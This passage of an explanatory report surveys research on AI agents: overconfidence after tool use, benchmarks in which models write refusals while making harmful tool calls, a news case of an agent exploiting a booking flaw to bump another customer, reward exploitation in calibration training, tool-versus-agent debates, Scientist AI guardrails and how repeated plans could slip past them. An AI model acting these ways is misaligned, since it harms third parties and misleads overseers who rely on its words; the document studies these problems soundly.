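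| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Utility of its own decisions | Utility if it had followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 49.9% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 58.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76.1% | 47.4% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.7% | 84.1% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

The rule improved the results of all ten models, but every model still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know when they are uncertain but fail to act on that uncertainty. However, the models' confidence on these questions was too badly calibrated to show that they knew when they were uncertain. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, Gemini 3 Flash was right only about 39% of the time.

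Much of the improvement came from answering less often. Gemini 3 Flash's decisions agreed with the rule about 40% of the time, so if it answered nearly every question, under the rule it would have answered about 40% of them. Answering a random 40% would have raised its utility to about −0.21, most of the way to −0.169.

The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, support the conclusion better. GPT-5 nano's calibration error there was only 8.8%, so its confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. The rule still raised its utility, averaged over all penalties, from 0.156 to 0.264, because the model had not been using that confidence. Gemini 3 Flash was even better calibrated on these questions, but the rule raised its utility only slightly, from 0.366 to 0.386.

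The models were given the penalty but not the threshold, so they may have failed to work out the rule. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated the threshold directly. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and told them to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and more often on questions where it had been less confident in an earlier round that didn't allow abstaining. The other models' confidence also predicted their abstentions. The main measure of confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, but its stated confidence also helped predict when it would abstain.

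In a version of the test without a stated threshold, the researchers then altered the internal activity associated with confidence in one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed this activity furthest toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it furthest toward high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects the decision to abstain and isn't merely correlated with it.

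The models did not follow the stated threshold exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the threshold was 46%, it should have answered, but it abstained about half the time. The prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

Models therefore seem able to act on their confidence when the prompt states the rule, but a developer can't assume that they will derive the rule from the stakes. This would reconcile the two studies, although the different models and questions they used might also explain the results. A developer could avoid the problem by having the model report its confidence and letting the harness apply the threshold. How well this works depends on how well calibrated the confidence is, and on Humanity's Last Exam it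 would still have lost points.

### Confidence after using a tool

A model that is well calibrated in conversation may become less so once it has tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tools, with search, and with code execution. The table gives the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, counting only questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

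| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Factual questions needing several facts (HotpotQA), search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), running code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), running code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |

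Search made the model more overconfident. Code execution made it less overconfident, though it was still almost 90% confident in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns some text, which the agent takes as a sign that it has found the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison used only one model, and the search questions were about facts while the code questions were about mathematics, which could account for part of the difference.

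Search also raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot. For example, an agent that looks up treatment guidelines may give better advice overall but sound more confident even when it has misread them.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. When Xuan and colleagues added a reward for calibration, the search agent's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 52.8% to 30.3%, and its accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%. A different reward cut the error to 9.1% but also cut accuracy to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the reward, a problem Tan and colleagues also found with some calibration rewards.

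### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Safety tests of chatbots usually count a written refusal as a pass. A model with tools can write a refusal and still carry out the request. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 30 models. Its 108 workplace requests, such as deleting documents before a court could ask for them, were clearly unethical but sounded like ordinary tasks. The models had 21 general-purpose tools, none harmful in itself. One could filter job applicants by qualifications or by sex.

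The researchers wrote each request in five languages, with and without social pressure such as an appeal to a manager's authority. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They ran 194,400 trials in total. Models took harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when the system prompt told them to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests, and in 13.64% when it was neutral. A model that passes a test under one set of instructions may therefore fail under another.

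In 16,822 trials, a model made a substantive call, meaning one that contained real details and could change something. In 8.57% of these trials, the model made a harmful call while refusing or objecting in writing. Such cases made up less than 1% of all trials but about one in eleven of those with a harmful action. An auditor who read only the text could have mistaken them for safe responses. They were concentrated in a few models, occurring in half of Llama 4 Scout's 272 substantive calls but only 1% of GPT-4.1's 97.

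These figures depend on another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to classify each case from the request, reply and tool call. To check its classifications, one of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. The researcher agreed with o4-mini on 14 of the 21 cases it had classed as a refusal with a harmful call, a precision of 0.667. Of the other seven, three were harmful calls without a refusal and four were not clearly harmful.

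Correcting for o4-mini's labelling errors raises the estimated rate from 8.57% to 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. Its precision of 0.667 would by itself lower the estimate, but o4-mini also missed some cases. The researcher found a refusal or objection in 2 of the 24 cases that it had labelled as plain compliance. That label covers 86% of all substantive calls, so a small error rate there adds many cases. The correction assumes that one person's judgments of Portuguese cases hold for the other four languages.

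Other checks leave little doubt that models sometimes refuse a request and still make a harmful call. o4-mini found this in 8.7% of a sample, and two other AI judges found it in 8.2% and 6.9%, although AI judges may share the same mistakes. Bonás and colleagues also ran the recorded calls in a simulated company. Of the calls that o4-mini had classed as harmful despite a refusal, 69% changed something, such as a file or an applicant's status.

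Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same pattern in six models from six developers, using fixed rules instead of an AI judge to identify forbidden calls. Every model sometimes refused in its text after making a forbidden call. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs. Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the researchers scored only the final message. A model may have declined to reveal confidential data that it had already accessed.

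### The same request in chat and with tools

When a developer tests a model in chat before giving it tools, the model may refuse a request in the test and carry it out later. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests, one in plain chat and others with tools available.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those refused, share that led to an unsafe call with tools |
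|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 look equally safe in chat, but when given tools, Qwen3 was more than twice as likely as Llama 3.1 to carry out a request it had refused in chat. The wording of the requests may explain part of the gap, because the versions used with tools named specific tools.

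Command R's low rate is misleading. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, but it also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test with a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

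A test that counts only harmful actions therefore gives better scores to models that rarely use their tools. To check for this, Bonás and colleagues also gave their 30 models legitimate tasks, and the models completed 82.8% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate tasks and took no harmful action on the matching harmful requests, so a model can be both useful and safe on this test.

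Testing only tool calls can also miss harmful text. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models harmful requests with a link to a relevant web page. Mistral 7B opened the page in only 7.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the seven, but gave a harmful answer in 67.2%, mostly from what it had learned in training.

### Why words and actions differ

Developers have trained models to refuse mainly by rewarding the models' written replies. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose tool calls partly through separate learned habits, which this training doesn't fully reach. Their experiment recorded only behaviour, so it can't confirm this explanation.

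In each of the five models, Gupta and colleagues identified an internal signal that differs between harmful and harmless requests and is associated with refusal. In four of the models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls, with a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.86. But when the researchers restored the signal to its level in chat, most models still made most of the unsafe calls. Where the change helped, it usually stopped the model from calling any tool rather than leading it to choose a safer one. A weaker signal is therefore only part of the explanation for unsafe calls.

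Failure to recognise harm seems to play a smaller part. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models with tools retain substantial information about whether a request is harmful but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. The equivalent in the sepsis example would be software that estimates risk much as before but applies a different cut-off once it can place orders.

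Some of the measured difference probably comes from measurement error. AI judges mislabel cases, models look things up before refusing, and researchers word the chat and tool versions differently. These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The difference appears with both fixed scoring rules and AI judges, and the changes inside the models don't depend on how anyone labels a reply.

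### Training and newer models

If the habits behind words and actions were entirely separate, teaching a model to refuse in writing would not change its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. None of the examples included tool calls.

After training, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, which still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B improved least. It had called the tool for 70% of harmful requests before training, so it would still have called it for about half afterwards.

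The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one used it noticeably less, and one produced garbled, repeated calls. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings, so better settings might have worked for more of them. The three successes show that training on text can carry over to actions, which is evidence against a complete separation between what models say and what they do. It is not yet known whether training on tool calls themselves would work better, and Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly.

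Some newer models did much better in Lumen-bench. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made no substantive calls in 6,480 trials of harmful requests. This is encouraging, but the requests were plainly wrong and each trial was a single short session. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, which included requests designed to manipulate the model, the slightly older GPT-5.2 refused but also made a forbidden call in 21% of runs under a neutral prompt and 7% under a safety prompt. The newer models' better results could reflect better training or an easier test. None of these studies included the most capable models of late 2026.

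### Judging an agent by its answers

A hospital could instead test the agent in a copy of its record software, with invented patients, and log both its messages and its tool calls. The test should include both proper and improper orders, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. It should also use the system prompt and languages that staff will use. With the ethical system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1.2% of Lumen-bench's English trials and 40.2% of the Hindi ones.

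To check whether the agent acts on its confidence, the hospital could ask it for the chance of sepsis in each case and compare the answer with its orders. If the hospital's threshold for ordering antibiotics is 10%, an agent that reports a 5% chance and orders them has failed the check, even if its scores are perfectly calibrated. For some of the cases, the hospital should get the estimate and the orders in separate sessions, because asking for a number first might change what the agent orders.

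Good results would still not justify removing the limits on what the agent can do. When Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden tool calls and remove personal data from what the tools returned, the amount of confidential information in the text replies fell for all six models. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came from the software.

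## Proposals to limit powerful AI to prediction or advice

Software that blocks forbidden tool calls protects people only from actions that someone thought to forbid. Some researchers have proposed a broader restriction, building powerful AI that only predicts or advises. People, or a separate program that people can inspect, would then take every action.

### The 2012 exchange over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 under the name "tool AI". He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to work out how to give a powerful AI safe goals. His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

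According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and the main alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all software, and so could leave out the instruction to act even in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of task. He argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps includes an instruction to bring about an outcome.

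Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He objected mainly to the second step, because a very capable program may have reasons that nobody can follow. If it proposes a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, people may be unable to check even that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Someone then has to specify what makes an explanation good, and simple specifications go wrong. Suppose the program picks the answer that leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient dies by suicide, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. If the program instead picks the answer with the best outcome, it may say something false because believing it would lead the user to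 that outcome.

Stuart Armstrong, who later helped design the counterfactual oracle, argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that an effective plan would probably consist of ordinary-looking steps, such as funding a particular laboratory or emailing a particular politician. The user would have to judge the plan by its summary, so the criteria for a good summary would matter as much as an agent's goals do. People couldn't choose those criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans would do. Armstrong added that a plan fails if people reject it or stop halfway, so a search for effective plans favours those that people won't want to stop. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that the AI is one of its controller's most useful resources, so the best plan will often give it a larger role.

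Commenters replied to Armstrong that he assumed an opaque system, whereas Karnofsky had imagined one whose reasoning people could inspect. A more important distinction in the same discussion is between two kinds of program that only give advice. A program that reports which bridge design scores highest for strength doesn't select its report for its effect on the reader. Armstrong's warning applies to a program that does, because it scores each plan by what would happen after people read it.

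### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares tools with three other classes of AI.

| Class | What it does | On a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Computes and displays results, without a design that pursues goals | Lists treatments with a score for each |
| Oracle | Answers questions | Answers "How likely is sepsis, and what would help?" |
| Genie | Carries out one command, then waits for the next | Treats one patient for sepsis when a doctor asks |
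| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate | Runs the ward so as to keep deaths low |

An oracle may give the same answers as a tool but have a goal, such as being right as often as possible. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's concerns that such an oracle might manipulate users into asking easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable. People could also misuse an oracle that did neither. Most agents of 2026 resemble genies, because a user sets a task and the agent stops when it considers the task finished.

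### How the predictions fared

Gwern, an essayist on AI, predicted for two reasons that agents would displace tools. The first is economic. People want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and a person who must approve each step slows the system down. The pressure to remove that person grows as the software improves. Suppose a decision takes 30 seconds of computing and 30 seconds of human review. Dropping the review doubles the speed. If the computing becomes ten times as fast, a decision takes 33 seconds with the review and 3 without it, so dropping the review makes the work 11 times as fast.

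This prediction has held up well. In *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe a shift from chatbots that answer one question at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. Many users of coding agents have turned off the requirement to approve the agents' actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that argues AI is dangerous, also explains that companies build agents because users want them.

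Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to read, test or compute next will learn and reason better. He offers a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools, since an agent can always decline to act and simply answer. The proof assumes that the agent learns when to decline, and it concerns performance, not safety. The evidence so far is favourable but mixed. Search nearly tripled one small model's accuracy on factual questions, though it also made the model more confident when wrong. But language models get much of their ability from training to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action. Gwern himself notes how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after such training.

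Karnofsky's prediction has held up less well, though it looked better when the leading systems were chatbots. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing chatbots but thought Gwern's prediction was winning. Tools are no longer the default picture of AI. But Karnofsky was right that working out an action can be separated from carrying it out, since a developer can make the same model advise or act by changing the software around it.

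Yudkowsky was right that software doesn't naturally consult people before acting. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders on their own, because asking a person isn't worth the effort. His main warning concerned systems far more capable than their users, and the agents of 2026 are only a partial test of it. He expected a wide gap between instructions that sound benevolent and programs that behave benevolently. A commenter in the 2023 discussion observed that making a language model follow a user's intent had turned out to be about as hard as stating that intent in plain English.

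Agents still go beyond what users intend. Lu and Bengio recount news reports of a man who asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested the flaw by removing the person at the front of the queue, and could not restore the place when the man told it to. He had stated his goal in plain English but not the limits on how the agent could pursue it. The case also supports Karnofsky's view of safety, because a tool would have reported the flaw, and the other customer would have kept the place unless the man chose to exploit the flaw himself.

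### Scientist AI

Current training methods create an incentive for AI tools to mislead their users, though Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to do so. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that please the rater. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite flattery by chatbots as an example of the resulting harm. They add that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation.

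Scientist AI, a proposed alternative to AI agents, began as a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). According to the plan, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, greatly limit the ability to act and try to eliminate the goals. A 2026 paper divides the design into three stages, which are converting the data, training a predictor and deciding which of its answers to release.

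In the first stage, software would convert every source in the training data into one of two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Anything else becomes a record that someone made a statement, with the source and date. A patient's blood pressure reading would be a fact, while a doctor's note of "probable sepsis" would be evidence only that the doctor wrote it. The system must treat "the patient has sepsis" as a separate statement and infer from all the records whether it is true. Whenever a record reports a claim, the system must consider, as one possible explanation, that someone made the claim because it is true.

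The second stage trains a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely any statement is, given the records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a starting estimate (the prior) by how well each possibility explains the evidence. Suppose the prior probability that a product is safe is 70%. The manufacturer would call it safe 99% of the time if it were, and 90% of the time if it were not. After the manufacturer calls it safe, the posterior is

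0.7 × 0.99 / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 72%.

A manufacturer's claim that its product is safe hardly changes the estimated probability that it is safe, because the manufacturer would probably have made the claim even if the product were unsafe. If an independent laboratory would call a safe product safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time, its approval would raise the estimate from 70% to 91%. A model that merely imitated text could repeat either statement with equal confidence.

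The Predictor only approximates the posterior, because calculating it exactly for every statement about the world is impossible. A second network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each and averages over them, and users can read the statements as an explanation of the answer. More computing should bring the Predictor's estimates closer to the posterior, but not necessarily closer to the truth, since the data or the prior may be misleading.

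A further requirement at this stage, consequence-invariant training, is meant to prevent the Predictor from acquiring goals. Developers train it on a fixed set of records and may not reward, rank or select a version based on the actual or expected effects of people using its predictions. This rules out keeping whichever deployed forecaster has been most accurate, which can favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of publishing an answer. If developers later observe those effects, they can add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run.

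Formally, training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of future outcomes that the prior considers equivalent. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to published predictions. A predictor that satisfied the same symmetry could not steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping positive and negative numbers leaves zero unchanged.

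The third stage puts the Predictor behind a guardrail. A separate program, the scaffold, sends questions to the Predictor and controls what happens to the answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold, α. Human designers choose the harm and the threshold.

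With α = 0.5, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It would release one that raised the chance from 10% to 11%, a rise of only 0.11, although it adds ten times as much expected harm. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Withholding an answer about a patient in septic shock, for example, would not be cautious.

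The same check can screen an agent's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The scaffold compares these estimates with thresholds and then allows the patch, blocks it or asks a person, so the system as a whole acts on the scores even though the Predictor only outputs them.

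### What the safety theorem bounds

An imperfectly trained Predictor might still be dangerous, for example by understating the risk in just those cases where an accurate estimate would stop a disaster. The 2026 paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The probabilities in this comparison come from the ideal posterior, not the real world.

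The theorem groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far each is from the ideal posterior. It then states that, at any point in training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most R × C, or one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because no probability can exceed 1.

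The proof is that, by definition, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. This bound is useful only if R and C are small.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that severe harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

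Without independence, though, the number is not very informative, because a single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. A predictor that gave the same harm estimate whether or not the scaffold released a reply would never trigger a guardrail with a threshold above zero. If one predictor in a thousand had this flaw in some band, and the chatbot's unfiltered replies were harmful enough, R would be at least one in a thousand, however many errors the harm required. Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that widespread errors raise a predictor's loss, which moves it into a different band. But R is the worst case over all the bands, including that one.

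For C, they argue that training which never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions would not systematically select for dangerous predictors. It could still select for them by accident, if the features that guide training were more common among dangerous predictors. They suggest checking whether such features predict dangerous behaviour among predictors with similar loss.

Bengio and colleagues have not shown that either R or C is small. They say that the case for a small R is a conjecture, not yet proved for any specific scenario, and that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

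The wider safety argument also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, but checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 per answer would let them all through. If their effects added up, the odds would be about 148 times as high, turning a chance of one in 100,000 into roughly one in 675. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment but leave the details to future work.

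The paper offers a simpler fallback argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing, the Predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so the system will be safe in the limit if the posterior is. This argument does not cover a network with finite computing power. It also depends on the system learning what statements such as "the patient has sepsis" mean, including in areas where the data contain mostly claims and few measurements. The paper reports no experiments and does not provide a finished method for converting sources into records.

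### A predictor inside an agent

A user could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, then having software carry out each answer. The 2025 paper itself describes this risk. The Predictor would have no goal of its own, but the combined system would pursue the user's goal. If the Predictor honestly forecast a ruthless agent's next move, the software would carry out that move.

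Bengio and colleagues respond that the goal would then be in the scaffold, where people can read it. The Predictor could also screen each step before it ran. Being able to read the goal would be a real advantage over current agents, whose goals are hidden in a network's weights. However, the arrangement depends on the operator keeping the guardrail, and the theorem explicitly excludes the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

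### Accurate answers that steer people

An honest system can still influence what people do, as the cancer centre's accurate survival forecasts did. Scientist AI is meant to stop the system from choosing answers for their effects. It estimates posterior probabilities, and each question has only one correct value, whereas a tool that writes summaries can choose which true facts to include.

Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, so the scaffold's choice among them influences what happens. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. These rules make the influence visible but don't eliminate it. A question based on an impossible premise has no determinate answer, so the 2025 plan calls for the system to detect and reject such questions.

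The people who write the questions can also influence what readers conclude. A hospital manager who asks only about the side effects of antibiotics will get accurate numbers that give a misleading picture. If the scaffold combines hundreds of probabilities into a readable report, it still has to solve Armstrong's problem of choosing a good summary.

### When the harm estimate is wrong

The guardrail can be no more reliable than the Predictor's estimate of harm, and the theorem covers only departures from the ideal posterior. If the data contain little about a new kind of danger, even the ideal posterior may underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate question that their theorems do not settle. They expect that, as training continues, confident errors will become rare among the questions people actually ask, but a catastrophe may begin with an unusual question.

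A guardrail's rare errors matter more when an agent searches for a plan the guardrail will accept. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and the errors are independent. If an agent submits 10,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive the guardrail. The 2025 plan would require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and to use a stricter threshold when its estimate is uncertain. Limiting the number of attempts would also help.

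The Predictor's network might also represent a danger internally without this showing in its answers. Requiring explanations in ordinary language should expose some of this knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem. Current language models would be a weak substitute for the Predictor because their probabilities often conflict when the evidence is verbal. The 2025 plan proposes fine-tuning one as a short-term guardrail, but the theorem's argument would not cover that guardrail because the 2026 design excludes starting from such a model.

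Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several, and also recommend restricted permissions, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent can't detect or alter. For example, the booking service could have stopped the gym agent without any forecast by checking whose reservation the agent was cancelling.

### Competition and misuse

If Gwern is right, a company that used only predictors would lose to one that used agents. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can run searches, query databases and execute code while the Predictor stays free of goals. They also argue that their data format preserves all the information that ordinary text contains, so the Predictor should in principle be able to match a language model. Nobody has yet shown this with a trained system. Starting from scratch would mean giving up much of the investment in existing models.

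The Predictor is more plausible commercially as a way to screen agents, because it would not have to replace them. It would still add cost and delay to every action it checked, particularly if it had to be as capable as the agent. A company under pressure could raise the threshold or screen fewer actions. Karnofsky thought that anyone who released a powerful agent for advantage would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was to stop people from doing so. Agents are now ordinary products, so that remedy would require rules that bind competitors too.

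People could misuse the Predictor even if it worked perfectly. Better predictions would make it easier to design biological weapons and tailor propaganda, which are the 2025 paper's examples. The guardrail could refuse such requests, but whoever controls the system can change what counts as harm or remove the guardrail. The paper concludes that technical measures are not enough and also calls for laws and international treaties.

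### Output, training and use

Two systems that output only probabilities can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on whether developers selected them for the effects they have once deployed. Since the form of the output is the same, most of the difference in safety must come from the training.

The form of the output matters because it determines whether anyone can intervene. When a scaffold carries out whatever the Predictor scores as safe, nobody can refuse, and the system is an agent even though its central model only predicts. Limiting a model to scores or advice is a useful safeguard when people actually make the decision, but it cannot make up for training that rewards manipulation or for a program that executes the advice automatically.

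## Who is held responsible in law for a score, a recommendation or an action

A company that sells only scores can argue that its customers make the decisions and should answer for them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument before the Court of Justice of the European Union and lost in December 2023.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%. It described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and added that lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data-protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court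 of Justice to interpret the law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reprints the judgment and notes that companies had assumed Article 22 would not apply if an employee took the last step in the decision. A bank employee had done so in this case.

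The Court held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score affects applicants like OQ by leading banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court also reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank could not provide it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

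Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's statute on scoring was such a law.

In February 2025 the Court explained what information people can demand about an automated score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

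### When the scorer's duties depend on the lender

The SCHUFA ruling makes a credit agency's legal duties depend on what its customers do. Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could be a decision if one bank applies a fixed cut-off to it, but not if another weighs it against other evidence. Yet the agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know whether a bank, landlord, employer or insurer will use the score, or how.

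Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, add that agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. They therefore consider the Court's premise questionable. But the Wiesbaden court had made a finding about what lenders actually did, which the contracts don't show.

That finding does not prove that a bank relies on the score. A bank that carefully checked every applicant's income might still refuse almost everyone with a low score, because many of them really couldn't afford the loan. Measuring the bank's reliance would require looking at cases where its own assessment conflicted with the score. The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding and did not set a test for measuring reliance.

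Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit score as a decision. It also cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, however lenders use the score. Either approach would let agencies know their duties in advance and close the gap in OQ's case. A disclosure rule would also avoid applying Article 22's restrictions to scores that hardly influence anyone.

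### Medical advice: the number of options and the time to check them

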